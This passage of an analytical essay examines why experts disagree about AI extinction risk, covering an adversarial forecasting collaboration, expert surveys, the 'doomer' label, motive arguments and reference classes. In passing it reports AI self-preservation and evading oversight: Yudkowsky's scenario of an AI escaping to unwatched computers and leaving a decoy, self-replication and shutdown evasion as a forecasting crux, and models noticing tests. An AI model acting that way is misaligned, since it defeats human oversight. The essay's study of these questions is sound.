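This summary of the dispute is useful, but not all of its details are right. The models treated the other four clashes, including the one about bugs, as consequences of the forecast about speed. But Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still say that nobody can keep software perfect for a century. The two men's disagreement about whether safety requires perfection also has little to do with speed. Someone could accept part of both conclusions, just as engineers manage the risks of flying without being able to guarantee that no aeroplane will ever crash.

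The label "present fact" is also doubtful. LeCun would presumably accept that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. He disputes whether a rogue AI would cause extinction, and no existing data can settle that. The true share of factual disagreement may therefore be even lower than 19%.

LeCun's argument that AI has no evolved desire to dominate is missing from the list, although he made it in the same interview. Yampolskiy's extracted argument contained nothing about drives, so LeCun's point did not contradict it. The method can only find disagreements on subjects both people addressed.

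Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme has no category for disputes about what counts as evidence, so the models had to classify these as something else. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, told Fridman that the extinction warnings contain no testable hypothesis and contradict themselves, because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky described a mechanism in which an AI finds security holes, moves to computers that nobody is watching closely, improves itself there and leaves a decoy behind. The two disagree partly about whether such a story is evidence at all.

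Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later judgements about which premises clashed and why. The percentages come from those judgements. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of experts, and all the pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions. I trust the broad pattern more than the exact figures.

 

### Eight weeks of argument

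Public statements can't show whether opponents would agree if they had to listen to each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

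The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. Permanent rule by machines counted only if it had one of those effects. Participants then read, wrote forecasts, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

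The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end among sceptics, and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive.

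The groups understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side's account of its opponents' best arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Both sides also used the same kind of argument. Sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned said many things would have to go right for it to survive. Either argument can seem decisive, depending on which outcome a person assumes is the default.

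### What would change their minds

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's position. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts for some of them. Before any of these questions were answered, the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

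| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: catastrophe if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
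| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The question about evaluators was the best of those expected to bring the sides together. If the evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If they didn't, the concerned would worry slightly less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The often-repeated figure of about one point in twenty comes from this calculation, so it is a forecast of the answer's effect, not a measure of how much the debate narrowed the gap.

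The number is small partly because of arithmetic. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now says 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Confident people must therefore expect to stay confident, even if they are open to evidence.

The Hugging Face attack does not meet the evaluators' standard, because OpenAI could still pause its tests. But it should lead a sceptic to put the probability that AI will meet that standard by 2030 above 1%.

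For both the concerned and the sceptics, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Looking to peers can be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes their mind has usually learned something new. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group will respond slowly to evidence. The concerned would also learn something from superforecasters changing their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing theirs.

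The answers to six of the questions would give the median member of either group no information about the risk of extinction. The six included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Much of the public argument about AI's economic effects is therefore irrelevant to these participants' views on extinction.

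### Agreement over a longer period

The two sides were much closer on what AI might do over the next thousand years. The organisers asked about a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

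These forecasts show that the sceptics did not think AI was harmless. But they are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because they cover so many outcomes and nobody will be able to check them for centuries. If the sceptics' 30% had referred only to extinction and been spread evenly over time, they would have given about 2% by 2100, not 0.12%. Most of the 30% must therefore concern milder harms or later centuries.

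Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics also tended to think the world was more resilient, and the two groups differed on how well people could coordinate to regulate AI, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

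With only 22 participants, most rankings of individual questions could be due to chance. Many forecasts took only ten minutes. When the organisers asked the concerned group how they would react if AI killed increasing numbers of people in separate events, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37% in a ten-minute version of the question and 17% in a longer one. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, so some stubbornness was likely. Even so, the lack of movement is striking compared with similar projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

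### Whether sceptics simply don't know the arguments

The superforecasters had 80 hours to learn the case for concern. Most AI researchers have spent far less time on it, so they might be sceptical simply because they are less familiar with the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

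Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that may escape control, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlapped. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

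Many of the experts surveyed did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, or knew only the term. Those who knew less about such ideas worried less. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

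Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Recruitment may also explain part of the pattern, since most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and they both know the vocabulary and worry a great deal. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to unfamiliarity.

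A small experiment within the survey tested whether reading about the risks changes experts' opinions. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random: one by Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This is a weak test, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But the superforecasters read far more and could explain the arguments well, and their estimate of the risk still rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the danger without much thought, but it does not explain why informed people still disagree.

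Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably the most likely to reply. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many experts hold each opinion.

### The cruxes

Four questions recur in these studies, and a person's answers to them probably do much to determine how worried they are:

- How quickly will AI become much more capable than people, and will engineers have time to correct failures in weaker systems first?
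- Could people recover from a serious failure, so that trial and error would work for AI as it did for turbojets?
- Does the history of technology apply? Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.
- What do present systems show about future ones? Sceptics generally wanted to see a dangerous ability before they would raise their estimates. The concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, but said they would worry less if years of progress went by without such an ability appearing.

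## The "doomer" label and arguments from motive

Someone could answer all four questions without knowing anyone's financial interests, but much of the public argument is about those interests or about what kind of people give the warnings. Critics call them doomers and accuse them of selling a product, lobbying for rules that would hurt their rivals, or preaching. The people who are concerned reply that many of the critics have money in the industry. Several of these charges are at least partly true, so it matters what would follow from them.

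### From peak oil to the White House

Wiktionary's first definition of *doomer* is a person who believes that the world will run short of oil and that a depression and then mass starvation will follow. In the 2000s such people met on internet forums, and some prepared for life after the collapse. Outsiders were already using the word as a put-down by 2009. Around 2018 an internet meme turned the doomer into a gloomy man in his twenties who smokes, dresses in black and has stopped trying. Journalists then applied the word to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked that attitude because he thought it led to the same inaction as denying climate change.

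Most of the people critics call AI doomers have not given up. They want governments or companies to act at once, so a label that suggests despair describes them poorly.

The word "doomer" became common in arguments about AI in 2023. That April, soon after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Gary Marcus asked whether he counted as a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, answered him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. By her criteria, a doomer invents scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, has absorbed too much science fiction, wants AI stopped, thinks that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and asks frightened people for support. She added a seventh criterion, ignoring trade-offs, from the policy analyst Adam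 Thierer. She thought that Marcus did not qualify, but that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, met all seven.

By her definition, a doomer's claims lack evidence, so anyone who calls Yudkowsky a doomer in this sense has assumed what a sceptic needs to show.

By November 2023, "doomer" also referred to a faction. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman, supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, blamed "Doomers" for the coup. One post quoted by Fortune (2023) told "Doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot and that nobody polite would listen to them again.

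David Sacks then brought the word into government. He was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and over eight months he applied it to several different things:

- In June 2025 he was talking about jobs. Struyk, in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*, reported for CNN that Sacks did not expect AI to cause a giant wave of unemployment, days after an AI executive had warned that the rate could reach 20%.
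- In August he was talking about a forecast. The "Doomer narratives", in the post reprinted in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), were predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a "godlike superintelligence".
- In November he was talking about a network of donors and campaigners, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".
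- In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he was talking about low public optimism and strict laws. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported that he called this a "self-inflicted injury".

"Doomer" can therefore refer to a forecast, a mood, a movement or a policy, and plenty of people fit one description without fitting the others. Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, but he runs a company that builds AI. He told a podcast in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, according to Fortune (2025). Fourteen months later, he asked the industry to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt to building data centres, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wants limits on them, but people can support either policy without having any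 view about superintelligence.

Lumping these together lets a good argument against one of them pass for an argument against all of them. In August 2025, Sacks had real evidence against the forecast that one model would run away from the rest. The leading models were scoring about the same, and companies kept overtaking each other. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", in the version quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). But the evidence has little bearing on whether several closely matched companies might each build a system they can't control.

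The Trump administration partly changed its mind about AI safety in May 2026. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Then Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that officials saw a threat to national security. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that officials then discussed an executive order that could lead to government review of new models before release, which is close to the policy they had scrapped. It also reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to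 let about 120 companies use Mythos, up from about 50.

The officials were worried about hacking, but they had not come to believe that AI may kill everyone. Four months later Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Their alarm is still good evidence that the hacking risk is real, because they had mocked such fears for a year and it was embarrassing to stop.

### Four charges against the people who warn

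The best-known charge is that the warnings are advertising. Weiss-Blatt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company selling fearsome power has no reason to worry about scaring off customers. She compares this with the panic over political disinformation on Facebook, when people who said the company's ads could swing any election were unintentionally telling advertisers how well the ads worked. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling called the warnings "part fundraising" and partly a matter of ego. The article noted that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. After Coxon's resignation, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx advised readers to be cautious about the industry's warnings and not to treat the people who build AI as the most trustworthy sources on where it is going.

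Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, made a related but different complaint in a 2021 essay. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's most sensational claims and turns them into dangers (Quotes Journal, 2023). If a company claims that its product can read minds, such a critic warns that it will read people's private thoughts, and neither checks whether it can. These critics may be sincere and may earn nothing from the company. Vinsel is accusing them of gullibility, so the remedy is to check the company's claims rather than the critic's finances. LeCun (2023) recommended the essay and described criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers.

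In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that its warnings were a bid for favourable regulation. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that was hurting startups. Regulation can favour large companies in this way. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a startup with 20 employees may close. The effect depends on whom the rule covers. A bill confined to the largest models, like the one that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have burdened Anthropic and OpenAI and spared most startups. Anyone can therefore check the charge by reading the rules that a company asks for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing"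 and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The charge that there is a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is about funding. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces it to Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict rules on AI or a halt to it. She attributes more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Others included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange. Elon Musk's foundation gave the Future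 of Life Institute about €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021.

The funding is a good reason not to treat the organisations' conclusions as independent. Sacks went further and said that the money had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The survey is poor evidence of propaganda, because China and the United States differ in many ways, and Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism is lower in Western countries generally. Propaganda about extinction should also have made people afraid of extinction, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest this. Open Philanthropy also paid for the eight-week debate between sceptics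 and the concerned, which hardly changed the sceptics' views.

The last charge is that fear of AI is a religion in disguise. LeCun wrote in 2023 that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to tell from an apocalyptic religion, with prophecies of fire and brimstone and an all-powerful being that does not exist. The resemblance is easy to see, and Vermeer also called extinction forecasts "prophecies". But a story about the end of the world can resemble Revelation and still be true, as the story about the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is. Weiss-Blatt predicted that the doomers would never admit they had been wrong. This is the useful part of the charge because it can be checked, and some people have changed their minds, including Dalrymple and several of the concerned participants in that debate.

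Critics often combine these charges, although some of them conflict. If frightening people is good marketing, the industry should be glad that Americans are frightened. Sacks sees that fear as a problem for the industry. At a June 2025 event where he dismissed the fear of mass unemployment, he complained that "we're losing this perception battle" to doomerism and urged the audience to "speak out on behalf of industry", CIO Dive reported. The same fear may attract investors and repel voters, but anyone who makes both charges has to say which effect the companies are counting on.

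### Charges against the sceptics

Arguments from motive apply equally to people who play down the warnings. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an official, and his firm invests in technology companies. Marc Andreessen, who told Lex Fridman that the extinction warnings were untestable, also invests in them. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he compared the warnings to a religion. Jensen Huang, whose quarrel with Amodei provoked the angry podcast interview, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown. This side has at least as much money at stake as the other.

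Many sceptics, including Ball, Mitchell and Marcus, have no such financial stake, and Marcus would like the leading companies to be weaker. They do have readers who expect scepticism, as Yudkowsky has readers who expect alarm. Those expectations are a weaker influence than money, but they make it unpleasant for anyone with a following to change their mind in public.

Sceptics are also given a hostile label, "denialist". Like "doomer", it lets the speaker avoid answering an argument. It implies that sceptics reject a settled scientific finding, like people who deny that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. Climate scientists agree on that finding and have measured the warming. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction, so LeCun is not denying a consensus. The label is as unfair to him as Weiss-Blatt's seven criteria are to Yudkowsky.

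### Why a bad motive does not make a claim false

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. C. S. Lewis made fun of one version of it in an essay of the 1940s. He invented a boy named Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis named this method Bulverism, and complained that one has to show that a man is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong.

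Lewis also gave the example of a man who works out that he has a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to do the sum, because studying the man's mind won't show whether he is right. The man's psychology is relevant only if the sum is wrong, when it may help to explain the mistake.

Adelstein made the same point to Roytburg, saying that some wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Russell's argument about the coffee-fetching robot would be just as good or bad if Anthropic had paid him to invent it. The same applies to Thorstad's criticisms of the power-seeking theorems and to LeCun's story about evolution.

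Lewis's friend could do the sum, but much of what people say about AI is testimony, such as an insider's word that the next models are frightening, rather than an argument that a reader can work through. The companies work with models that the public has not seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how people who try today's chatbots wonder what the fuss is about, and when the companies say that tomorrow's will be far more powerful, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". A reader who can't check a claim has to ask how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false, and that depends on motive.

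Motive also matters in judging what a speaker may have left out. A company can publish only accurate test results and still mislead by choosing which tests to publish. Motive matters a great deal in deciding whom to trust with power, because someone can prove that AI is dangerous without showing that he should run the agency that licenses it.

### An executive and an employee

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. The likelihood ratio from the leaking house example measures how much more likely. All the numbers here are invented.

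Suppose 60% of the people who work at a company come to believe its future systems are heading for catastrophe if that is true, and 30% believe it even if it is false, because worried people are drawn to such jobs. An executive whose shares rise when the technology sounds powerful always warns the public if he believes in the danger, and warns them 80% of the time if he doesn't. An employee can warn the public only by resigning and giving up a large payment. Of the employees who believe in the danger, 5% do this, and none of the others do.

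If the danger is real, the chance that the executive warns is 60% plus 80% of the remaining 40%, which makes 92%. If it isn't, the chance is 30% plus 80% of 70%, which makes 86%. His ratio is 92 divided by 86, or about 1.07. The employee's chance of resigning is 3% if the danger is real and 1.5% if it isn't, so her ratio is 2. A listener who starts at 10% ends up here:

| What the listener hears | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New estimate |
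|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive warns | 92% | 86% | 1.07 | 10.6% |
| One particular employee resigns and warns | 3% | 1.5% | 2 | 18% |
| At least one of 100 such employees resigns and warns | 95% | 78% | 1.2 | 12% |

The listener learns almost nothing from the executive, even if he is honest. She learns more from the employee, but less than the drama of resigning suggests. If 50% of the believers resigned instead of 5%, the chances would be 30% and 15%, and the ratio would still be 2. Giving up money can show that the employee is sincere, but it can't make her a better judge of superintelligence.

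The last row applies to most news stories, because the public hears about whichever employee resigns, not about one chosen in advance. In a group of 100, somebody will probably resign whether or not the danger is real. (The figures assume that the 100 decide independently.) A rising number of resignations would be more informative than any single one.

The same calculation applies to reassurance. If an investor who stands to lose from regulation would dismiss the danger 95% of the time when it is real and 99% when it is not, hearing him dismiss it should lower a 10% estimate that it is real to only 9.6%.

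Coxon resembles the employee more than the executive. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as saying that he left before his shares vested and so no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He does still own shares in OpenAI, though he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that the word "doom" is "kind of silly". A propagandist would be unlikely to volunteer either statement. He did gain an enormous audience, however. The AkitaOnRails blog post *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), which treats the whole week as deceptive advertising, points to a Pirate Wires report about a PR firm behind him. If the report is right, the firm may help to explain how far his posts travelled, but he still gave up his Anthropic shares.

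He told Mills that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work. This was the most useful thing he told Mills, because others can check it. Researchers with no connection to his resignation have found the same, so a reader need not consider his motives to judge it.

### How well the marketing theory fits

In its simplest form, the marketing theory holds that companies talk about catastrophe because this makes their products sound powerful and so brings in money. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect the warnings to have started when there was something to sell, to come from people who profit, and to stop or turn out to be empty when they start to cost those people money.

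The first prediction fails. I. J. Good had no product to sell in 1965, and Bostrom was selling only a book in 2014. Even one of Weiss-Blatt's own examples fits her argument poorly. She quotes what Altman said in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, about the guns, gold and gas masks he kept in case of disasters such as an attack by AI. OpenAI needed donors and staff by then, so the remark may have helped it, but the company had no customers to impress.

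Resignations also fit the marketing theory poorly, since a company does not profit when its researchers leave and call it reckless. Nor does it obviously profit when current staff demand outside intervention, as about 1,400 employees of the leading companies did in July 2026, in an open letter to the US government that The Next Web describes. The companies' own hype may have fooled their employees, as a defender of the theory could say, but that is Vinsel's charge rather than the marketing theory. The employees would then be sincere, and the question would be whether they are right.

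The theory better explains calls to slow down. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Under those conditions, Anthropic would not have to slow down until its peers agreed. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) valued the company at $965 billion. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Marcus said that such talk from the two companies "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash. Campaigners from the group Stop AI, who want far more than Marcus does, also called the commitments empty. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

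OpenAI appeared to give up more. Days after Coxon's posts, Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Analysts had expected a sale of at least $60 billion, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes. The article adds that OpenAI may have planned to wait anyway, in which case it would have given up nothing by citing safety.

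Anthropic's share prospectus, which a company must give to potential investors, looks at first like the strongest evidence against the theory. It warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) found that a draft devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks and only 48 to describing the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Few if any public companies have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. The newsletter The State of AI argued that existential risk had been an easy subject for Anthropic to talk about for five years, and had helped it stand out from competitors, but that this changed when its officers and directors had to sign a legal document about it.

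Signing a prospectus makes lying in it riskier, but the law still gives companies more reason to list a risk than to omit it. Investors can sue over a danger the company hid, but seldom over one it disclosed that never happened. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic had also talked publicly about extinction for years, so leaving it out would have looked strange. Its lawyers would probably have included the warning whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the warning is little evidence either way. The prospectus is also partly a sales document. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presents the share sale as a step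 towards reducing AI's risks. The filing treats a loss of control mainly as a threat to the company's reputation and a trigger for regulation.

Fear can also hurt a company with products to sell. Another issue of The State of AI observed that danger appeals to people who want to be early but alarms purchasing managers who want to keep their jobs. It reported that the AI companies were toning down their language as their share sales approached. But if a commercial motive explains both giving warnings and softening them, it doesn't predict much. Anthropic may have avoided the problem by selling carefulness, which is good for business whether or not the company is sincere. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* found that openness about risks did not seem to have hurt the company, which then got 80% of its revenue from businesses.

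The theory still explains well why executives prefer to talk about dangers that make their technology sound powerful rather than about its unreliability, and why safety so often turns out to require what a company already wanted. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it gave "the competitive landscape and safety implications" as its reasons for not disclosing how the model worked. Quotes Journal's article points out that such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a model can do. The theory also offers one explanation of the gap between what companies say about risk and the resources they devote to safety. Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety work, which seems low for a company whose head of alignment science fears extinction within a decade. Competition could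 also explain that figure, since a company that devoted much more might fall behind.

When asked in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* whether Anthropic was staging "safety theater", Amodei said that people can verify some of its claims now and that others depend on the future. His actions are easier to judge than his sincerity. Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission, and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model was a small step in that direction. Because the company gave something up, the delay is better evidence that Amodei means what he says than any of his essays. But a company concerned mainly with its reputation might also have chosen a delay that short.

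## What past warnings and past surprises show

Sceptics also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. People have predicted for about a century that technology is about to destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay of April 2026, makes this case well. It lists predicted disasters including nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and, most recently, AI. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

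Palladium dates the popular fear of catastrophe to the end of the First World War. Railways and electric light had changed daily life after about 1860 without making the public expect disaster, though a few intellectuals worried that the coal would run out. After 1918 nearly every commentator in the West feared that the next war would end civilisation, and this fear helped to produce the League of Nations and the naval disarmament treaty of 1922. Palladium suggests that all these predictions may have a common cause, which operates whether or not a particular danger is real. If so, the popularity of a doomsday prediction is weak evidence that the danger is real.

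That is a good reason to ignore how many people fear AI, but it doesn't remove any other reason for concern. Palladium accepts this and writes that the reasoning behind each prediction "should be evaluated apart from the broader trend".

The list also contains fewer clear failures than it seems to. The fear that the next war would end civilisation was fairly tested, because the war came and bombers destroyed whole cities, but civilisation survived. The predicted worldwide famine didn't happen. But most warnings about nuclear war were about what would happen if one broke out, and none has. Global warming is still under way.

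### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases chosen for comparison with a new one, and the choice can decide the answer. If the class is failed predictions of doom, the rate of catastrophe is zero. General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, the class Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, have caused many accidents but no extinctions. Of the species that met a more capable rival, such as the large mammals that the concerned had in mind in the eight-week debate, many died out. The Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

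A good reference class is defined without mentioning the outcome. "Failed doomsday predictions" doesn't qualify, because it excludes every prediction that came true. The class has to be something like "serious warnings about a technology", which also includes the correct warnings about asbestos.

The cases in a reference class should also share whatever would cause the outcome in question, so the same class can be useful for one question about AI and useless for another. An electric motor can't make plans, so the history of electricity is little help in judging whether people could lose control of a machine that can. It is much more useful for estimating how long a factory takes to reorganise. Rival species do pursue their own ends, but people can design and test AI or choose not to build it, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them.

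Size matters too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of an event that has never happened in *n* trials, if one starts with no idea how common it is. The chance that it happens next time is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if five predictions of apocalypse have failed, the sixth has a one in seven chance of coming true. This shows how little five cases can prove, and is not an estimate of the danger from AI. The chance would fall to 0.1% only after 998 failures, so a sceptic who believes 0.1% needs some other reason, such as Vermeer's finding that killing every human is physically very hard.

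Field's two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent, would naturally choose different classes of past cases to compare it with. History can't show which choice is right, because that depends on what sort of systems people build.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Warnings about health and the environment have a longer record, which people have checked case by case. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of how often governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry for examples, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed people from industry, universities and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them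 from a handful of books.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. Their verdicts were as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
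| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic had looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

This result is embarrassing for the people who compiled the lists, since their "false alarms" included seven times as many real dangers as false ones. Hansen and Tickner drew their cases from accusations of false alarm, so they were testing the claims of regulation's critics, not the accuracy of warnings in general. Their result therefore does not mean that only 4 warnings in 88 are mistaken.

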